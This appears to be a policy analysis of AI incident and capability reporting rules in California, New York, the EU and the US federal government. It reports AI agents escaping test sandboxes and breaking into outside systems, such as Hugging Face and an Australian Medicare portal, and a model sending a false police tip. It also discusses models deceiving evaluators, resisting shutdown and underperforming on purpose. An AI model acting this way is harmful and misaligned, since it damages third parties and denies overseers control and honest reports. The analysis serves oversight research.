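OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice if a model hacked into a computer or obtained confidential data. It also wanted stricter security rules throughout development. One expert suggested that these rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors would find them harder to afford.

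Whatever its motives, OpenAI had identified a problem that a wider definition of "incident" would not solve. SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its tests poorly can go a long time without having to report anything. In July, the victim noticed the incident first.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act against OpenAI without an incident report. He announced an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it had ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI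 over hacking risks*).

The lawsuit relies on laws that aren't specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta claims that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. He also claims public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. He wants court orders to end the alleged practices, $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing, restitution, and any profits from the violations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single OpenAI out. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

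According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. The state therefore learned of over 50 further incidents by investigating. An investigation can obtain much more information from a company than a four-item report can, but authorities need a reason to open one. Here the reason was a break-in that the victim had already made public.

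A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had separately sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. It is seeking an injunction barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

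Another OpenAI incident took much longer to come out. In June 2026 one of the company's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the Australian technology publication Information Age.

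SB 53 would have done little for Australia even if its definition had covered the breach. OpenAI would have reported to California, which may pass incident reports to its legislature, governor and agencies, and to the US federal government. The law does not mention foreign governments or the owner of the breached system.

### Definitions that require less harm

New York nearly adopted a much broader rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered any known case of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But it also covered several kinds of event that might hurt nobody:

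- a frontier model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested
- theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized or malicious use of a model

The developer had to report these events if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The list closely followed one in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

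The 2025 New York text probably would have required notice too, because the models did something nobody had asked for and the sandbox failed. OpenAI could have disputed whether this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the dispute would rightly have been about how dangerous the models' behavior was, not whether anyone had been injured.

New York's 2026 amendment replaced that definition with one modeled on California's. Stolen weights and loss of control now count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, and deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has since passed its own law, S.B. 315. Snow told the Assembly hearing that New York's and Illinois's laws were very similar to SB 53, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats all three as part of an emerging consensus built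 around published safety frameworks.

The European Union also defines incidents by their results, but its threshold is lower. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. There is no billion-dollar minimum, so the $300 million attack on a hospital chain would almost certainly qualify. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also have a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including cases where a model copies out its own weights.

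It is less clear whether Article 55 would have applied to the Hugging Face incident. Access to customer datasets might have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But one of the models was for internal research only, so the dispute over whether the AI Act covers in-house models also applies here.

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which the US Congress has not passed, would drop the harm requirement for both stolen weights and loss of control. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in an earlier federal bill. The commentary concludes that the government would see a lot but could still act only on large events, which would seriously limit anyone hoping to use the reports to stop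 a training run.

| Rule | Weights stolen, no injury or damage yet | Control lost, no injury or damage yet |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless the deception clause applies |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless the deception clause applies |
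| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not reportable under the Act's definition, though the Code of Practice covers serious breaches | Not reportable unless it breaches fundamental-rights law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Reportable | Reportable |

### Whether a report should require harm

There is a reasonable case for California's approach. People can usually agree on whether someone has been injured, but "loss of control" could describe anything from an agent that emails the wrong person to one that attacks a power grid. If OpenAI's own witness could not say whether the Hugging Face incident qualified, a smaller company would have little chance of classifying a less dramatic one. Companies unsure of the boundary might report everything, leaving the Office of Emergency Services to sort through it. Companies might also run fewer tests that push a model hard, since those are more likely to go wrong.

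The worry about the volume of reports looks weaker now that there is a number. If four companies each had 80 incidents a year in testing, they would file 320 reports, a little more than one per working day, each with a date and a few paragraphs. Some would be trivial, but others would be warnings. Snow testified that OpenAI had detected similar misbehavior by its agents in the weeks before the July attack and had not managed to fix it in time. With a report in May or June, the state would have known about the problem before another company was harmed.

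Harm can also be a difficult test to apply, because even an obvious injury often has no obvious connection to a particular model. Thomas McClellan of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks told the hearing that it would be very difficult to identify attacks launched through a frontier model. Anthropic's witness described attackers who break an operation into small steps, give some of them to less capable open-weight models and return to a frontier model to finish. If such an attack shut down a water plant and people fell ill, the frontier developer might see only a few harmless-looking requests. By contrast, the developer can see in its own logs that a model has left its sandbox, provided it checks them and the model hasn't tampered with them.

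Drafters could solve the drafting problem without requiring an injury by naming specific events, such as a model entering someone else's computer system without permission, or anyone copying its weights without authorization. OpenAI's proposal for monitoring uses examples of this kind. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents and Anthropic's three cases, without anyone having to decide what loss of control means. The harm requirement is easier to defend for vaguer categories, where a developer would otherwise have to guess what counts.

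### Capabilities that cause no incident

Even the broadest of these rules applies only after an event, so a developer with excellent containment could train the most capable hacking model in the world and never have an incident to report. If the service that fetched software packages for OpenAI's sandbox had contained no flaw, the models would have stayed inside with the same hacking skills, and no incident law would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about those skills. Anthropic's three cases similarly depended on a misconfigured environment.

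Anthropic came fairly close to showing this in April 2026. In controlled testing, its Claude Mythos Preview model found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, including a flaw in the security-focused system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. People could learn more about AI hacking from these results than from most incidents. Anthropic chose to publish them, three months before the Hugging Face break-in. They were not incidents under SB 53 because they were test results. In August OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and paused some internal work until it had stronger security. That announcement was also about what a model could do and didn't require an incident.

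Incident reporting suits hacking fairly well, because small break-ins are likely to come before catastrophic ones. Chemical and biological attacks may come without smaller incidents first. A model that coaches a novice through making a nerve agent is doing what its user asked. It hasn't escaped or deceived its developer, and its weights haven't been stolen. Unless the developer detects the misuse, the first event anyone notices could be the attack itself. This is why some proposals, including the AI Incident Reporting Act in the US House, would make the capability itself reportable.

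A regulator can still receive an incident notice during training if an incident happens to occur before training ends. Suppose that on day 60 of the invented run, testers test the hacking ability of a saved copy of the partly trained model, and it escapes its sandbox and breaks into another company. If the developer notices at once, a rule like the FRONTIER Act's would require a report by day 63, with 37 days of training left. If the sandbox contains the model, the regulator hears nothing and training continues, even though the model is the same.

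## How evaluation results reach governments under current rules

Developers of frontier models write extensively about their own test results, and laws require some of these documents. A government may therefore read about a model's hacking skills even if the model never leaves its sandbox. Anyone who claims that current law requires no notice of dangerous capabilities has to check all of these documents, as well as the less formal ways in which officials find out what a model can do.

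### California's frameworks and release reports

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but lets large developers choose the capability thresholds in the frameworks they publish. One company could set its chemical weapons threshold at meaningful help to a novice, and another at help that even a trained chemist couldn't find elsewhere. Both would comply, but they would mean very different things by saying that a model had crossed the threshold.

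If a large developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised in its framework to tell the state about every crossed threshold would therefore have a legal duty to do so. But the law doesn't require that promise, and a company that made it could later drop it, as long as it published the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It could also raise a threshold that a model was about to cross, and the public might not find out for a month.

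Test results appear in the transparency report, which a developer publishes on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that companies usually publish alongside a model, is enough if it covers these points. The company may cut material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it cut and why, and keep the full text for five years. This provision gives state officials no right to see more than the public does.

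SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company therefore needs no report for a model still in training or for a finished model that it keeps for itself.

### California's confidential summaries

For models used in-house, California relies on the periodic risk summaries that SB 53 requires large developers to send to its Office of Emergency Services. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable" schedule by telling the office in writing. The law doesn't define "reasonable", so a company could argue for six months.

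These summaries are the only documents about capabilities that SB 53 requires a company to send to the state when nothing has gone wrong. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" but does not list tests, scores or methods to include. A company that had made no assessment would have nothing to summarize, although its framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the company must follow that framework.

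A summary could cover a model that is still in training if the model is already in internal use, a term SB 53 doesn't define. Engineers using an early version to write code while training continues would surely count. If only testers have used the model, the company could reasonably conclude that it isn't in internal use yet.

The law also calls for "written updates, as appropriate". This could mean that a company should write to the office between summaries when a test turns up something alarming. SB 53 would then contain a weak requirement to report capabilities, with no deadline. But the phrase could also mean only that the company should tell the office when its schedule changes. That reading is at least as natural, because the phrase comes directly after the part about the schedule.

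It isn't clear what the state would do with an alarming summary. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not the summaries. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the provision that lets the office pass incident reports to other authorities doesn't mention them. The state's reporting portal accepts incident reports and the periodic summaries, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which doesn't list a form for reporting a newly discovered capability.

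An employee can report evaluation results outside the company's reporting schedule. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many of the people who run dangerous-capability tests. A company may not forbid them to tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. They can report during a training run, and the state can forward what they report. But the law does not require them to report, and a dangerous capability that the company has secured well might not qualify as a specific and substantial danger, so a tester would have to be fairly sure that it did before risking their career.

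### The EU Code of Practice and its risk tiers

The most likely exception to the claim is in Europe. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* spells out how a company can do so. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signing the Code is optional, and providers can demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

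Signatories write a framework, as in California, but the Code specifies its contents in much more detail. The company must define measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

The company must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. SB 53 does not require such a forecast. The company must approve its framework within four weeks of sending the Commission its compute notice, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The forecast can therefore arrive before training starts or early in the run.

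Suppose a company sorts its models into three tiers of chemical weapons capability. A tier 1 model repeats textbook facts, a tier 2 model speeds up the work of a trained chemist, and a tier 3 model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The company's best model is at tier 2, and its framework includes a forecast of a 60 percent chance of a tier 3 model by the end of 2027. Early in 2027, halfway through a training run, a test shows that the unfinished model is already at tier 3.

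The Code makes it likely that somebody will have run such a test, because signatories commit to "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. Signatories choose when to run them and justify the timing in the framework. These "trigger points" can be based on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or other factors. Reaching one requires a test but does not in itself require a notice to the regulator. The evaluations can be automated, and they don't have to meet the scientific standard that the Code sets for full ones. Signatories must complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market, though a worrying result from a lighter test can bring it forward.

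The Code does not require the company to send the AI Office its tier 3 result. The company may continue developing the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. This is close to a conditional halt, but the company decides whether the condition is met, and the AI Office normally reads about the decision when the model reaches the market.

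### Whether a new tier requires an updated framework

The result can also reach the AI Office less directly. Signatories must keep their frameworks up to date and reassess a framework when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined". The Code gives as one example a model that has developed materially changed capabilities. After the reassessment, the company updates the framework without undue delay and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of its approval.

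The company could argue that nothing has undermined its framework, because it defined tier 3 in advance, listed the safeguards that tier 3 would need and is now putting them in place. The AI Office could answer that the forecast, at least, is obsolete, because a company that has a tier 3 model can't go on predicting when it will have one. The AI Office has the better argument, because the Code requires signatories to keep the forecast current, and under its preamble they should read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

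Even so, a framework update is a poor substitute for a capability notice. The five days run from the company's approval of the update, and the Code sets no deadline for that approval. The update doesn't have to contain the test result or identify the model, but it must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. An official who reads the changelog closely might learn of the result from a line such as "forecast revised after a model in development reached tier 3".

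### Model Reports

The detailed results go into the Model Report, which is far more informative than anything California requires. The company must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and how it ran and scored the tests
- what it did to elicit the model's best performance, and how the risks compare with and without safeguards
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
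- a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail
- any available reports from independent evaluators

An official who read this could judge independently whether the nerve agent test was any good, which would be very hard to do from one of SB 53's summaries.

The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver it up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report gives the reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the evaluation results. The AI Office could therefore receive the results after the public has started using the model.

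For models that already have a Model Report, the Code contains something close to a real capability notice, because a finding about the model can trigger the duty to report. A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities and new evaluation methods that show the old assessment to be materially inaccurate. If researchers find a better way of questioning a released model and discover that it could have coached the novice all along, the company has to revise the report and give it to the AI Office. The company must finish the revision "within a reasonable amount of time" and deliver it within five business days of approving it.

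The same rule could apply to some training. Developers often continue training a model after releasing it, and the Code lists further post-training among the changes that can require an update. The company must complete the update before releasing the changed version. The rule does not cover a large new pre-training run for a separate model, because that model has no report to update.

The company also provides an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It doesn't have to if the model's capabilities haven't changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Each report includes a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in capabilities, so a report on an older model could include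 some information about one still in training.

Finally, the AI Office can request evaluation results. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results, ready to provide on request, and the measure doesn't limit requests to models already on the market. The office can make a request even if the company hasn't found anything dangerous, but it needs a reason for making the request at that time.

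### The 2023 executive order

The United States once had a broader federal reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require reports from companies developing models with more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The companies had to keep the federal government informed about planned and current training, and about the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behavior.

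This duty still depended on the model's size rather than its capabilities, so a company whose tests found nothing had to report that too. A good argument for requiring every result is that officials, rather than the company, then decide which results are dangerous. A company that had to report only dangerous results would have obvious reasons to decide that its own weren't. Officials also have to read a lot of unremarkable reports, but that seems manageable with only a handful of companies training models of this size.

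The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office in January 2025. The administration's own order of June 2026 is a notable departure from that position, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

Since the revocation, federal officials have continued to see test results under agreements with the companies. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) inherited agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI announced in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta still had no agreement in June, when the White House urged it to submit its models, as Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

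Under these agreements, the government runs tests itself. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that the companies had not released. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that officials can see the model's underlying capabilities. Experts from across the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

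This is probably the most accurate route, because nobody has to trust the developer's account of its own tests. But a company can decline to take part, and the May announcement describes the agreements as driving voluntary improvements to products. Unreleased models may also already be finished when they are tested, since a company can keep a model on its servers for months between the end of training and its release.

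Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary cooperation, and no British law requires a developer to give it a model or a test result. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

Since May, the American center has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. By November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center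 also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Under this arrangement, test results may reach the president's staff faster, but it will be harder for anyone else to learn them.

### The June 2026 order

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is unusual because it centers on a capability threshold. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and training compute is not part of the definition.

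The order also called for a voluntary framework with three elements. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses.

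The words "under development" mean that a developer could approach the government in the middle of a training run, but doing so would be voluntary. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. That wording doesn't rule out a duty to notify, but the order doesn't create one either. The framework described in the order also covers only cyberattacks, so a developer couldn't use it to report a model that could coach a novice through making a nerve agent.

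When a threshold is classified, a developer can't compare it with its own results, so it depends on the government to tell it whether its model has crossed the threshold. The secrecy is understandable, since a public benchmark for cyberattacks could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass or fail it, but it makes the system hard for outsiders to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes involving federally funded research centers, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money.

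The framework met its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the final version contains firmer commitments than the order does, such as a promise by signatories to approach the government as soon as a model passes a certain score in their own tests.

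### The routes compared

| Route | Status | What sets it off | What the government gets | Can it arrive during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | Law | A date (yearly review) or a change to the framework | The developer's thresholds and methods, no results | Yes, but without results |
| SB 53 transparency report | Law | Release | Public summary of risk assessments and results | No |
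| SB 53 internal-use summary | Law | A date, every three months or on the developer's schedule | Confidential summary of any assessment | Only if the company already uses the model internally |
| SB 53 employee disclosure | Protected by law, not required | An employee's decision, usually after a finding | Whatever the employee knows | Yes |
| EU Code framework | Voluntary code | The compute notice at first, then a date or a finding that undermines the framework | Risk tiers and a forecast of reaching the next one, no results | Yes |
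| EU Code Model Report | Voluntary code | Release | Full results, methods and samples | No |
| EU Code Model Report update | Voluntary code | A finding, a planned change or a date (six months) | The same, revised | Only in further training of a model that already has a report |
| EU evaluation records | Kept ready under the code | A request from the AI Office | Detailed description of tests and results | Yes, if the office asks |
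| 2023 US executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Model size, with reports on an ongoing basis | Training plans and red-team results | Yes, while in force |
| US and British testing agreements | Voluntary | Agreement between developer and institute | The government's own test results | Possibly |
| June 2026 US order | Voluntary | A request from the developer | Results on a classified cyberattack benchmark | Yes, if the developer asks |

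### How far the claim holds

None of the American or EU statutes described here clearly requires a developer to tell a government, by a fixed deadline, that a test has found a dangerous capability. The wording of Article 52 of the AI Act comes closest, but the Commission currently uses training compute to decide when it applies, and its standard is how a model ranks against other models.

No current rule clearly requires developers to give prompt notice of a dangerous capability found while a new model is in training. However, a company that has signed the EU Code must tell the AI Office if it learns that a model it has already released is materially more dangerous than its Model Report states. If it learns this about a new model in training, it probably has to revise its forecast, which would give the AI Office a strong hint.

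Under current law, governments learn quite a lot about AI capabilities, but mostly on dates that don't depend on when a test finds something.

The AI Office could narrow the gap without a new law. It knows from a signatory's compute notice that a large run is coming and roughly how big it will be, and from the company's framework when during the run the company plans to test. If a company has committed to testing each time training compute doubles, the office could ask for the results shortly after each test is due, whether or not the company thinks they are interesting. This would turn a duty to keep records into something like a capability report during training, although the results would come from the lighter tests and only from companies that signed.

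## Proposals to make a dangerous capability itself reportable

The AI Incident Reporting Act would fill much of this gap. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on June 25, 2026. Under the bill, a developer that found its model could help a novice make a nerve agent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, even if the finding came from a test and nobody outside the company had used the model.

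The bill is far from becoming law. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no amendments. Two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, became cosponsors in August, but PRIA's legislation-tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists no roll-call votes. Even AI bills that cleared committee have stalled. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass Moran's bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

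### The seven reportable items

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers capabilities as well as incidents. Three of its seven items concern what a model can do: carry out cyberattacks, conduct AI research, and help with weapons.

| Item | What the developer must report | Does a test result count by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A model trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access | Often not, because of an exclusion for evaluations |
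| B | Theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model trying to copy out weights | Unclear for a model's own attempts inside a test environment |
| C | Capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure | Yes |
| D | Evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate AI research | Only if nobody prompted the model |
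| E | Capabilities that could materially help people get or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Yes |
| F | A near miss involving any of the above | Rarely |
| G | Anything else the Secretary adds by regulation | Depends on the regulation |

All three capability items require a link to serious risks to national security or public safety. The cyber item would almost certainly have required Anthropic to report the Claude Mythos Preview results it voluntarily published in April 2026.

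### Which models the bill would cover

The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after the bill's enactment to issue regulations setting "capability or other thresholds" and designating the models and developers that meet them. The Secretary would have to consult developers and outside experts, and give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities the bill makes reportable.

That instruction could make coverage depend on a model's ability to help with weapons. A developer then couldn't tell whether it was covered until it had tested for the same ability it would have to report. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that capability-based coverage gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities fully applies here. The words "or other" could allow Commerce to avoid this problem by using compute or spending to decide who is covered and capabilities only to trigger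 the report.

Commerce would also have to decide whether to designate models one by one or as a class. Designating them one by one would miss any unfinished model Commerce hadn't heard about, because the bill doesn't require developers to announce new training runs. A class such as "every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP" would cover the invented run from day 20, before the capability appears on day 45. The bill clearly allows for coverage during training, because it defines a covered developer as anyone who "develops or trains" a covered model.

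The definition also includes companies that substantially modify a model, for example by fine-tuning it, if the Secretary determines that the change takes the model over a threshold. A company that made someone else's published model much better at chemistry could therefore have to report, however little compute it used. The EU's notice duty would not apply to that company if it used less than a third of the original model's compute.

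### When the seven days begin

The deadline runs from the date the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. A capability exists rather than occurs, but the bill defines reportable activity to include capabilities, so a court would probably overlook the odd wording.

"Reasonably believes" requires less than certainty. A developer with a convincing result couldn't wait for a second laboratory to confirm it before reporting, and the bill directs Commerce to write rules that let companies report before they have all the facts and send supplements later. But on its natural reading, the phrase still requires the company to hold the belief. The bill doesn't add "or should have known", which would have covered a company that overlooked something obvious.

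A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of a problem can start very late. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic did not detect it until late September. The police could have complained about the tip, but nobody has a reason to complain about a capability that has not been tested.

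Commerce could set a deadline shorter than the seven-day maximum for initial reports, and would have to require faster reporting where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A developer that reports late could owe up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense.

### Near misses and notice to Congress

The bill would require a developer to report a near miss if one of the listed harms was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and was prevented only by luck. Its examples of luck include a third party's actions and a user's lack of ability or intent. If a model gave a user workable instructions for a nerve agent and the user lost interest, the developer would have to report it. The developer would not have to report the incident if its own filter stopped the instructions, even at the last moment.

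Hoefer describes a broader definition in the voluntary federal guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It covers any event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The federal guidance is better for finding weak safeguards, because engineers can learn a lot from a safeguard that barely held, but Moran's version would produce fewer reports.

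The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. According to a press release from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, evidence that a model can improve itself is one example of what would require this notice. But the bill's text refers only to imminent or ongoing risk, so a dangerous capability in a well-guarded, unfinished model might not qualify.

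The 30-day deadline for notifying Congress applies to reports under "paragraph (2)", which in that subsection covers supplemental reports. Read literally, the bill would let Commerce hold an initial capability report without notifying Congress until the developer sent an update. This looks like a drafting mistake that would be easy to fix.

### Why the exclusion for tests is limited to evasion

Item A excludes behavior only if an evaluation designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model wasn't in production use, and the behavior doesn't indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. California's law has a comparable exclusion for deception, but it doesn't include the last two conditions.

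The weapons and cyber items contain no exclusion for tests. Courts usually presume that legislators who put an exclusion in one paragraph and leave it out of another did so on purpose, and there is a good reason for the difference here. Testers can sometimes get a model to lie by telling it that it will be shut down unless it does, and the result may reveal little about its behavior elsewhere. But a model that produces a workable plan for a chemical weapon during a test has shown that it can produce such a plan. Excluding test results would remove nearly all the evidence of such capabilities that a developer can get before someone misuses them.

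The items also complement each other. A model that deliberately did badly on a chemistry test to hide its ability would be deceiving its evaluators. The exclusion wouldn't apply, because the test was designed to measure chemistry, not to provoke deception.

### What "unprompted" does to the research item

Item D is much weaker, mainly because its wording excludes work that someone prompted, and companies almost always use language models by prompting them. Suppose an engineer asks a model on Monday to find a better training method, and the model works alone for a week, runs 400 experiments and finds one that halves the cost of training. The item is surely meant to catch this kind of acceleration, but it would not apply because the engineer prompted the work.

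A narrower meaning of "unprompted" would help a little. It could mean that nobody asked for AI research in particular, as when a model told to fix a slow program starts training a better version of itself. That behavior would be alarming, but the definition would leave out nearly all the AI research that companies deliberately assign to their models. The word would also exclude ordinary evaluations of research ability, since testers have to give the model a task.

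Moran's office describes the item as evidence that a model can "autonomously" accelerate AI development. That is a better word than "unprompted", because the model in the example worked autonomously for a week after one prompt. Replacing "when unprompted" with "without substantial human direction" would cover that model and still exclude a coding assistant that completes a line at a time. Even then, the developer would have to report only if it knew or reasonably believed that the development could have serious implications for security or safety.

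Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has instead proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Whether a report could lead to an order to stop training

The bill encourages candor by restricting how others can use a report. Federal, state and local authorities may not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Nobody may use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative proceeding. Agencies may still use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety.

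Suppose an agency with the power to halt training used a report about nerve agents to stop a training run. The developer would argue that such an order is clearly regulation, and that because nearly all safety regulation prevents some risk, a broad reading of the exception would leave the ban with no effect. The agency would answer that the exception explicitly overrides the restrictions, and that stopping the run directly prevents the risk described in the report.

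The agency has the stronger argument, at least for a temporary order aimed at the reported danger. A court could give both provisions some effect by allowing such an order while forbidding the government to use the report for routine fines or general licensing conditions. But the outcome is uncertain enough that a company with 145,000 idle chips would probably sue.

Even if that case were won, the power to order a halt would have to come from another law, because the exception only permits the use of information. The Secretary's enforcement powers under the bill concern the duty to report, and its example of corrective action is producing missing records. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would supply a related power by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’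 under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Congress could settle the matter by stating in any halt law that a capability report can support a halt order. But a promise not to use reports for regulation would then protect developers much less, because a report could lead to weeks of lost training. The drafters would therefore have to choose between more candid reports and reports that can support an order.

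### A test result from the invented run

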